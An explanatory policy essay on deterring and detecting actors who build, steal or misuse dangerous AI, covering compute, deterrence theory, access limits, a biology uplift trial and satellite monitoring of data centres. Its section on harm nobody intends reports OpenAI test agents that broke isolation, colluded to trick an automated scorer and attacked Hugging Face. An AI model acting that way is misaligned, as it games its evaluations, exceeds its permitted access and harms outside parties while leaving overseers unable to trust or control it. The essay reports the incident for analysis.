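# Deterring and monitoring states and criminals that develop or acquire dangerous AI

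## Who might develop or obtain dangerous AI, and how deterrence works

Governments try to keep states, companies, criminal groups and individuals from building, stealing or misusing artificial intelligence (AI) systems that could cause mass harm. Such harms include engineered pathogens, cyberattacks on power grids and other infrastructure, and a sudden shift in military power from one state to another. Governments' tools include export controls on computer chips, identity checks on customers, criminal law, sabotage and treaties. Many of these tools come from the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and writers on the subject have also borrowed much of the vocabulary of nuclear strategy, especially the word "deterrence".

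### The actors

The United States and China have the money, engineers and electricity to train frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. They also have intelligence services that can try to steal what their own firms have not built. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state with sole control of a far superior AI could subdue its rivals, and that the rivals might attack first to prevent this. But a great power need not race. Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND suggests that Chinese leaders might let American firms lead, steal the results, and count on China to put them to better use (in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues).

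Some smaller states can buy chips openly and build large data centres, while sanctions prevent others from doing so. Hendrycks and his co-authors group "small pariah states" with terrorist groups as "rogue actors". That grouping makes sense for deciding who should not get chips, but less sense for deterrence. A pariah state has a government, territory and an army, so other states know where to direct a threat, whereas a terrorist cell may have none of these.

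State-backed firms have commercial motives, but a government can give them money, legal cover or help from its spies. Purely private developers could also build dangerous AI, even when they mean no harm. In the same RAND collection, Miles Brundage argues that competition already pushes AI companies to cut corners on safety and security.

Profit-seeking criminals want AI for fraud, extortion and break-ins, or want goods to sell, such as smuggled chips. They also want to stay free and spend the money, so penalties have some deterrent effect on them. Terrorist groups may want the harm itself. The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, is "slightly less concerned" about states using chemical, biological or radiological weapons with AI's help than about individuals, non-state groups and laboratory accidents. States face retaliation in kind and arms control agreements,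 and a state that releases a pathogen has to protect its own population from it.

Insiders are employees or contractors who already have access to a developer's systems. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) want governments to help vet insiders, because they think ordinary commercial background checks are too weak. The last group is lone users, meaning anyone with a laptop or a subscription.

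### Weights, training compute and H100-equivalents

What each of these actors can do depends on what a model is made of. A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training starts with nearly random weights. A computer runs data through the model, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats these steps an enormous number of times. The total number of arithmetic operations in training is the model's training compute.

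Running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it, so someone who copies the weights can use the model without paying for the training. The owner still has the original and may not notice the copying.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts need a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, after a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from a research group that tracks computing power, defines it as

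H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of one chip ÷ peak speed of one H100),

where speed means operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough, since chips also differ in memory and software; Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training. The unit measures capacity, and training compute is capacity multiplied by time. Ten thousand H100s running for 100 days do about as much arithmetic as 100,000 running for ten, if one ignores the losses from coordinating the larger number.

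Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, with perhaps 16 million in operation. It also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the total in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone had about 5 million.

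The list of companies that train frontier models is slightly different, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These estimates have wide uncertainty, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The totals cover research and service to customers as well as training, so they overstate what a single model needs. Even so, joining this group is clearly expensive. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about seventeenfold in two years and drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. The company has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026.

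No terrorist group or criminal gang is known to have the resources to train frontier AI models. Only large firms and states can do that, and everyone else has to acquire models that those firms and states have made.

### Routes to a dangerous model

An actor who wants to build a model needs chips, and can buy them openly, obtain them through front companies that hide the destination, or rent them by the hour from a cloud company. Renting raises little suspicion in itself, because two of the leading developers also rent chips. Smuggled chips are harder to count, and Epoch AI's estimates of Chinese computing power leave them out.

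Anyone who steals a model's weights does not have to build the model. Gekker and colleagues point out that the weights of a frontier model are the product of billions of dollars of research, which makes them a priority target for foreign intelligence services. Distillation is a cheaper way to copy a model. The copier sends many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. This does not require access to the original weights, but the copy usually has only part of the original's ability.

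Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it in private and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the publisher cannot recall it. Open-weight models have tended to trail the best closed ones, but Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect that openly releasing highly capable models would drastically raise the danger from malicious actors, for instance through help with biological weapons.

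The remaining route is to misuse a hosted model, which a company runs on its own machines and lets customers query without giving them the weights. The company can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts, none of which is possible once the weights are on somebody else's computer.

Nobody publishes figures for most combinations of actor and route, so the entries below are rough judgements of what is practicable in late 2026.

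| Actor | Train a frontier model | Acquire chips | Rent computing power | Steal weights | Distil a model | Use an open-weight or hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great powers | Yes | Yes, though export controls limit China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smaller states | A few, with foreign help | Yes, unless under sanctions | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes |
| Large and state-backed firms | Yes, the largest | Yes | Yes | With a state's help | Yes | Yes |
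| Criminal groups | No | In small numbers, or as smugglers | Yes, under false names | Hard | On a small scale | Yes |
| Terrorist groups | No | A few | On a small scale | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes |
| Insiders | Only on the employer's machines | No | On a small scale | Yes | Possible | Yes |
| Lone users | No | A few | On a small scale | Very unlikely | On a small scale | Yes |

The last column covers the largest number of potential offenders, and they give governments the least to monitor. Barnett and Scher note that frontier training currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, which helps to keep the projects visible to other states. Someone who asks a downloaded model for help with a pathogen needs only one computer. Monitoring data centres will not find that person, and controls that constrain a superpower may not affect them.

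### Deterrence, denial and prevention by force

Deterring someone means persuading them not to do something they might otherwise do. Deterrence by punishment threatens penalties such as prison, sanctions or retaliation. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, so it no longer seems worth trying. In both cases the actor can still choose whether to act.

The reasoning comes down to a comparison of expected values. The Wikipedia article *Deterrence theory* gives the standard version: the threat works if the chance that the threatener carries it out, times the cost to the target, exceeds the chance that the act succeeds, times its benefit. For secret or deniable acts it helps to split up the chance of punishment and to count what the attempt itself costs. Deterrence then holds when

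p × B − c < d × a × r × L

Here p is the chance of success, B the benefit and c the cost of trying. The chance that somebody detects the act is d, the chance that investigators then identify the culprit is a, the chance that the threatened punishment follows is r, and the loss it inflicts is L. Deterrence requires the expected gain to be smaller than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection, identification and punishment.

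The right-hand side shrinks quickly because the three chances are multiplied together. If each is one half, the offender faces a one-in-eight chance of being punished, and the penalty has to be more than eight times the expected gain to deter them. If any of the chances is zero, the size of the penalty makes no difference. All these quantities are the actor's own beliefs, so a monitoring system that police keep secret may help them catch offenders but won't deter anyone.

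Denial reduces what an attacker expects to gain. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, gives the example of a car owner who fits an alarm and leaves nothing valuable inside, so that a thief quite likely moves on to an easier car. An AI developer can do the same with encryption, isolated networks and strict limits on who can access the model weights. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply the idea to a whole country. They propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to deter attacks on it during the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people.

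Denial is expensive because the defender pays in advance, and it may achieve little if one weak point stays open. Mueller adds that an attempt must also take some effort or carry some risk. If c is close to zero and punishment is unlikely, even a tiny chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. For example, a hacker abroad can try again every night without the risk a burglar takes on each visit.

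A preventive attack aims to deny a rival the choice of acquiring a capability it does not yet have. Mueller's list of possible targets includes chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them. The means include missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination. He distinguishes prevention from preemption, in which a state strikes because it expects the other side to strike first. Preemptive war may be legal, but preventive war usually is not. The domestic counterpart of a preventive attack is arresting a suspect or seizing servers. A state can also threaten a preventive attack as a deterrent, hoping never to carry it out. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, for example, rival states would threaten to sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance.

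### Where deterrence breaks

The inequality fails in four main ways, and they make a usable test for any measure of restraint.

*No detection.* Inspectors who find a data centre may still not know what it is used for, because the same building can serve a chatbot, a drug company or a weapons programme. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, regard civilian and military uses of AI as virtually indistinguishable. An inspector would need deep access to industrial and military secrets to tell them apart. Copying a model's weights is even harder to detect, because the originals remain in place.

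Deterrence is harder when the victim can't identify the attacker. Mueller observes that no state could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a quiet intrusion or subtle sabotage may never be traced. He adds that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less. Gekker and colleagues report that the US government usually works out who was behind a major cyber operation. Proof that will convince the public is harder to produce, so the culprit can still deny responsibility.

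A threat to punish a powerful state may not be credible, because carrying it out would also harm the punisher, and the target knows this. A government can commit itself by announcing a red line, a limit it says it will respond to if crossed, but if the line is precise, an opponent also knows how close it can safely go. Mueller finds many examples from the past decade of American and Russian leaders who did not carry out such threats. According to Gekker and colleagues, the United States has not even said how it would respond to the theft of model weights, so a foreign intelligence service may reasonably judge the risk acceptable.

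A government that expects ruin if it waits may act despite the threatened consequences. The inequality misses this because it assumes that doing nothing has no downside. Mueller's example is Japan in 1941, and he thinks Chinese leaders facing decisive defeat in the AI race might feel something similar. Larger threats may not help much against such a government. Reassurance might help, if the government believes it, because it makes restraint less frightening.

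Threats and reassurance will do little to stop someone who wants mass death and does not mind dying. Fearon imagines an AI that lets individuals everywhere design and release deadly, highly infectious pathogens, and considers it obvious that "more than one of 8 billion humans would try to do this". He puts his hope in vaccines, antidotes and workable controls on the technology.

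## Does the danger lie in people's conduct or in their access?

A government could try to stop Fearon's would-be mass killer by acting on the person, through policing, prison or persuasion, or by keeping the means of killing out of that person's reach. A law against misuse burdens offenders, while a limit on access burdens everyone, including a hospital that wants to use the same AI tool to find security holes in its own network. Writers on AI policy disagree about which approach should come first. Others worry more about harm that nobody intends, which neither approach was designed to prevent.

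### Tools are general and users do the harm

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against restricting the tools themselves in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades and under human control. Their argument about misuse starts from the technical point that whether an output does harm usually depends on what someone later does with it, which the model has no information about.

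Their example is phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into giving up a password. The criminal might scan social media for personal details, pick an employee, write a persuasive email and then log in with the stolen password. Each step looks innocent on its own. A request for a persuasive email reads the same from a marketing department as from a thief, so a model strict enough to refuse the thief would also refuse the marketers.

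Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong downstream of the model, at the points attackers target. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training protect against phishing, and checks on purchases of materials or equipment protect against biological weapons. Those checks also limit access, though to laboratory supplies and not to AI, so the two camps are closer on biology than their general positions suggest. Defenders also benefit when powerful models are easy to get. Google has built language models into its tools for finding bugs in open-source software. If a government restricted such models, defenders would lose them, while a determined adversary could train its own.

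Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls on chips, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models. They expect these policies to fail. Knowledge of how to train a capable model is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. Society would also come to depend on a few companies and models, and would have few other defences if the weights leaked or someone discovered a flaw that the models shared.

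In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Kapoor and Narayanan qualify their argument. They worry little about sudden job losses because organisations adopt new technology slowly, but attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well societies prepare. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. If restriction can gain only that much time, they would rather put the effort into defence.

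They also admit that governments have mostly not done this. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies remain poorly defended. Strengthening them takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict an AI company almost single-handedly. This is a serious weakness in the argument as practical advice, because it relies on defences that governments have mostly not funded.

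Kapoor and Narayanan write less about punishment, but one of their historical examples is a law aimed at conduct. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein drafted a bill that would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions.

The policy researcher Helen Toner reaches a similar conclusion from more pessimistic premises in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She broadly accepts that widely available models could help someone cause thousands or millions of deaths. She still thinks a strict nonproliferation regime would be "both ineffective and freedom-damaging", and prefers building resilience.

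### Someone will use it

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the opposing case with a thought experiment. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If a piece of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, millions of people could have destroyed a city, and a few of them would have wanted to. Governments could not have confiscated all the glass and metal. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that nuclear bombs are hard to make, and that a later invention might be both as destructive and easy to make.

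Bostrom uses the term "the apocalyptic residual" for people who would help to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. Their motives might be ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity about what would happen. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. Because penalties would do little to discourage them, he regards deterrence as inadequate for sufficiently destructive technologies, even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught.

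The astronomer Milan Ćirković, replying to Bostrom, proposes that governments shrink the apocalyptic residual by deradicalising people. Bostrom had estimated that halving this group would reduce the risk to civilisation by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the technology will be. He treats it as roughly equally likely that one person could kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. If one person can kill everyone, half as many would-be killers is still far too many, and if each can kill only a million, civilisation may survive even the full number. Halving the group changes the outcome only in a narrow band between these cases. The range from a million to eight billion covers about 3.9 powers of ten and a factor of two covers 0.3, so the band is roughly 8% of the range.

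This makes limits on access look attractive. Bostrom suggests background checks and monitoring for staff in some biological laboratories. He also suggests having a few closely watched companies sell synthetic DNA as a service, so that people could not buy a synthesis machine themselves. Such limits work best in the early years of a technology, while it still requires rare equipment or expert skill.

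Restrictions on access stop working once the ingredients are widely available. For that case, Bostrom returns to monitoring people. He describes a "freedom tag", worn round the neck, which would stream video and sound from every citizen to software that looks for suspicious activity. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's output. He offers this as a picture of what protection might require and says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he considers well known. He also leaves open whether a technology as bad as easy nuclear bombs will ever appear. The economist Robin Hanson (Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*) doubts that technology is moving in that direction and worries about relying too heavily on governance.

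AI falls somewhere between plutonium and glass. The chips for frontier training resemble the first, and published weights the second.

### Harm that nobody intends

Bostrom's paper also covers disasters that nobody intended. One occurred in the American hydrogen bomb program, which controlled access more tightly than almost any other project. In 1954 its scientists expected a test called Castle Bravo to yield six megatons, or eight at most, because they assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the explosion. The other contributed even more, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

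People may also knowingly take a risk because they fear a rival. Bostrom imagines that the leaders of the wartime American bomb project had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that settling the question would take ten years of study. They might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Brundage complains that competition pushes AI companies to cut corners, which is the same kind of pressure on a smaller scale.

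An AI system can also take harmful actions that neither its developer nor any user wanted. This happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents (models that can carry out long series of actions on a computer) could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of practice tasks, some of which had mistakenly been made impossible to complete.

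OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. Many of these were about how to trick the automated scorer into passing them on tasks they could not complete. About 700 of the agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concludes that they were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked. No user had asked for any of this, and the agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks.

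METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they write that they marked any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had over a thousand very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their remit did not cover earlier incidents during training, so the cause of the behaviour is still unclear. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR now wants outside researchers to check whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, which might take weeks or months. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot".

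Narayanan and Kapoor had called catastrophic misbehaviour by AI systems a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. They argued that organisations try systems out on minor work first, so a system that pursued its instructions in an absurd or lawless way would fail long before anyone trusted it with anything important. The OpenAI incident counts against this argument because the agents were still being tested when the problem arose, and it affected a company that had no part in the test.

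The attack doesn't refute their broader claim, since it was not a catastrophe. Better security at potential targets would also help against an intruder with no human behind it, as they had argued. The incident is at least as awkward for people who want to limit access, because OpenAI is one of the few developers that almost any licensing scheme would approve.

### Multiplying the factors

A simple model shows how conduct and access fit together:

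expected attacks per year = people with access × share with catastrophic intent × yearly chance that such a person succeeds

Suppose 1.2 billion people use an AI system, one in ten million of them wants to cause a catastrophe, and each of those has a 0.1% chance of succeeding in a given year. Then 120 people have the intent, and there would be 120 × 0.001 = 0.12 successful attacks a year on average, or about one every eight years. The one-in-ten-million and 0.1% figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured either. If attacks occur independently, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − e^(−1.2), or about 70%.

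The table changes one input at a time.

| Scenario | People with access | Share with intent | Yearly chance of success | Attacks per year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.2 billion | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 0.12 | 70% |
| Bostrom's "one in a million" | 1.2 billion | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 1.2 | Over 99.9% |
| Half as many people with intent | 1.2 billion | 1 in 20 million | 0.1% | 0.06 | 45% |
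| Success ten times harder | 1.2 billion | 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 0.012 | 11% |
| Access for 12 million people only | 12 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 0.0012 | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to making such an estimate at all. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise theory to calculate from. Forecasters' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. The second row of the table supports their argument, since changing one unmeasured input multiplies the answer by ten.

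The model is close to worthless as a forecast, but it is more useful for comparing policies. Whatever the true numbers are, halving any one factor halves the expected number of attacks. Arguing over whether users or access are the "main" cause therefore makes as little sense as asking whether a rectangle's area comes mainly from its length or its width. A government does better to ask which factor it can reduce most for a given amount of money and lost freedom.

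Bostrom's estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would barely help does not contradict this, because he is estimating the chance that civilisation collapses. If there were 12 attacks a year, halving the number would still leave six, and a society that cannot survive one such attack would gain nothing. Reducing any factor helps most when the expected number of attacks is already low.

The model also simplifies in ways that matter for policy. It treats the factors as independent, whereas people with catastrophic intent will try harder than others to get around a restriction. It assumes that people without AI have no chance of success, which makes the last row of the table look better than it should. It leaves out the damage per attack, which vaccines and backup systems can reduce, and other kinds of harm, such as AI-assisted espionage.

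Its largest omission is the OpenAI incident. The share of users with catastrophic intent there was zero, so the formula predicts no attack. Accidents of this kind need a separate sum:

expected accidents = number of AI runs × chance that a run goes out of bounds × chance that the safeguards fail

Even this estimate is too optimistic if it treats the runs as independent. More than half of the roughly 1,200 agents that reached the message board joined the attack, after hundreds of them had spent days working together on ways to cheat.

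### What Aum Shinrikyo lacked

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo provides some evidence on the chance of success. It had the intent, and Bostrom cites it as an example of a well-resourced terrorist organisation. On 20 March 1995 the cult released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The cult also sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks it would probably have used them.

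*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs the cult's weapons programmes from interviews and letters with former leaders, some of whom were on death row. The chemical programme killed people, but the biological one failed, and NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that analysts had paid the failure far less attention. When Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, presented the study, he explained the difference by saying that a properly trained person can follow the recipe for chemical weapons, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". CNAS, the think tank that published the study, reported the remark in *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Danzig and his colleagues also found that the Japanese police pursued the cult only laxly, and that even this disrupted its weapons work.

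The first two factors in the model hardly matter for a group like Aum, because it certainly has the intent and will look for access until it finds some. The public's safety depends almost entirely on how likely the group is to succeed. Aum is a single case from before chatbots, but it raises the testable question of whether AI can supply the hands-on skill that the cult's biologists lacked.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial to test whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience the use of a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind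 and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group laboratory technique or told them which materials to choose. Participants attempted five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome. The finer measures slightly favored AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. In a post hoc analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74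 to 2.62. The models often proposed wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence either way. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. More practised users might have got more out of the models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to one. But the trial was also easier than a real project, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they carried out separate, partly simplified tasks.

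The models are also more than a year old now. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that make fewer errors in sequence analysis, where their participants got stuck, and they warn against reading their result as a worst case. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. The finding supports modest confidence about mid-2025 chatbots used by beginners, and very little about newer systems or trained biologists.

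With that caution, the trial helps to correct the table. Suppose that AI multiplies the chance of a successful attack by 1.42, as it seemed to do for a typical laboratory task. A chance of 0.1% a year with AI would then be about 0.07% without it. Taking AI away from everyone would reduce expected attacks from 0.12 to about 0.085 a year, a cut of 30%. At the top of the estimated range the cut would be 62%, and at the bottom there would be no benefit. Even the largest of these cuts is far smaller than the hundredfold reduction in the table's last row, because restricting access to AI prevents only the attacks that need AI to succeed. The benefit will grow if later models help attackers more, and it could become very large if they supply the skill that Aum lacked.

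### Which factor is cheapest to change

For biological attacks, reducing the chance of success currently looks like the best place to start. The trial's organisers gave 153 beginners a stocked laboratory, and nine completed the core tasks within eight weeks. That is about 6%, far more than the 0.1% in the worked example. A real attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials from somebody. Checks on orders of synthetic DNA and dangerous materials would hinder the attacker whichever AI model they used, if any. The checks would take legitimate laboratories some time and money, but would not restrict people's use of AI.

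Cyberattacks have no such bottleneck, because attackers need no special supplies. Defenders have to fix their software faster than attackers can exploit it, and getting a new capability first helps them. A temporary limit on access requires fairly little sacrifice, since a company can offer a powerful hosted model to selected defenders for a few months and then open it to everyone. Although Kapoor and Narayanan dislike nonproliferation, they regard evaluation before release as a comparatively mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare.

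A developer cannot take back published weights, whereas holding back a harmless model loses only some months of benefit. This is a reason to test models before release, though not to ban release permanently, and it is a weaker reason if an equivalent model is already available elsewhere.

It is fairly easy to influence the intentions of criminals who want money, but very hard to influence those of Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Police can still make a committed group less likely to succeed, as they did with Aum Shinrikyo, almost without meaning to.

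Screening customers does not prevent accidents in a developer's own tests. Background checks would not have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face, and the threat of prison would not have deterred the agents. But the company that ran them has managers, revenue and a reputation to lose. The threat of a penalty might well persuade an AI developer to spend more on containing its tests, though it would not deter a doomsday cult.

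## Finding AI projects that their owners hide

The threat of a penalty may make a known AI company more careful, but it does not affect a project that nobody has found. A government that wants to restrain a rival state therefore has to search for hidden projects first, and it can do much of the searching from outside the other country. Arms control specialists use the term "national technical means" for monitoring that a state does without the other side's consent, such as photographing sites from satellites and intercepting communications.

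Analysts have to find a building full of AI chips, learn what its owners run on them, and then judge how close the work is to a dangerous capability. Each step is harder than the one before, and most published research deals with the first.

### Heat, power and satellite images

Large AI projects use a great deal of electricity. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts (MW), roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. They also cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, give that estimate's range as 335 to 1,325 and note that it probably missed many Chinese sites and companies' private facilities. Nobody appears to have published a newer worldwide count, although companies have built many large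 data centres since.

Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, so a data centre needs cooling equipment, which shows up in ordinary satellite photographs. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and needs a cooling plant that looks far too big for the building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. One with 100 fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive exterior features.

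Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find undisguised data centres above 10 MW. They rely on a single test, in which a classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above that size and missed four smaller ones. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes ordinary satellite photographs as poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, but much better for following construction at a known address. A warehouse can have the same large, flat, pale roof, although trucks at its loading bays may distinguish it. Substations and rows of backup generators help to identify a data centre, but they vary between countries. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that Chinese substations are often inside a building, whereas American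 ones are usually in the open.

The two assessments are compatible, because recognising a data centre in a picture is much easier than searching a whole country for one. Suppose software recognises every large data centre but also wrongly flags 1% of ordinary industrial buildings. In a country with 200,000 such buildings, analysts would have to check 2,000 false alarms to find perhaps one hidden site.

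Automation may still make wide searches less work. *Tracking the Industrial Growth of Modern China with High-Resolution Panchromatic Imagery*, a study on a US military website, uses deep learning to estimate development at 419 industrial sites. The Cipher Brief describes a system in which an analyst would type a description of a suspicious site and software would find matching places that nobody had labelled. Neither method has been shown to find secret data centres.

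Satellite images can expose false claims about data centres whose locations are known. The developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structure was complete. Images from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August, according to the Federation of American Scientists report. The report also estimated the capacity of a new substation at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis from the size of an older one, and was about right. Estimates based on the cooling equipment were much rougher, ranging from 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW.

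Thermal infrared sensors measure heat directly and work at night, so they can help to tell a running site from an empty building. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider them especially promising for finding hidden data centres, because large amounts of heat are hard to mask. HotSat-2, a satellite launched in March 2026, can take thermal images at a resolution of 3.5 metres. But heat is weak evidence of AI, because other industries also give it off. SatVu, which operates the satellite, told DataCentreNews UK that it also wants to monitor steelworks and cement kilns.

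Electricity records are another source, if the searcher can get them from a utility or steal them. A data centre's demand stays nearly flat overnight, while an office's drops sharply. However, demand is also nearly flat at cold stores, telephone exchanges, some chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. The utility's records also don't include power generated on site.

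Even an accurate power reading is an increasingly poor guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google data centre holds 199,000 H100-equivalents and uses 237 MW for computing. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Power use would then have risen by two-thirds, and computing capacity to about four and a half times its earlier level. Someone who estimated capacity from power use alone, assuming the chips had not changed, would miss most of the growth.

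### Purchases, people and intercepted messages

Customs and company records show who buys chips, cooling equipment and transformers, and they cover more of the world's AI hardware than photographs do. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them, while its catalogue of large data centres gave locations for only 15% of the total. But records often name an owner but give no address for the hardware, and they miss smuggled goods and domestically made chips.

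Trade records can reveal quite small shipments. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips diverted to Hong Kong and China, together worth only about $13.4 million. But a large, sudden purchase may be legitimate, for example when a cloud company expands or a reseller stocks up before a price rise. Similarly, bank records may reveal a shell company making a large payment for hardware, but many lawful businesses also use complicated ownership structures.

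States also publish more than one might expect. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents from the Chinese military. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the think tank SCSP, maps Chinese AI data centres. The Washington Times (July 2025) reported that the study's findings included an underwater computing centre off Hainan that supported AI assistants based on DeepSeek's models. Strider sells this sort of intelligence, so it has an interest in showing that it works. States are also unlikely to advertise for suppliers to their most secret projects.

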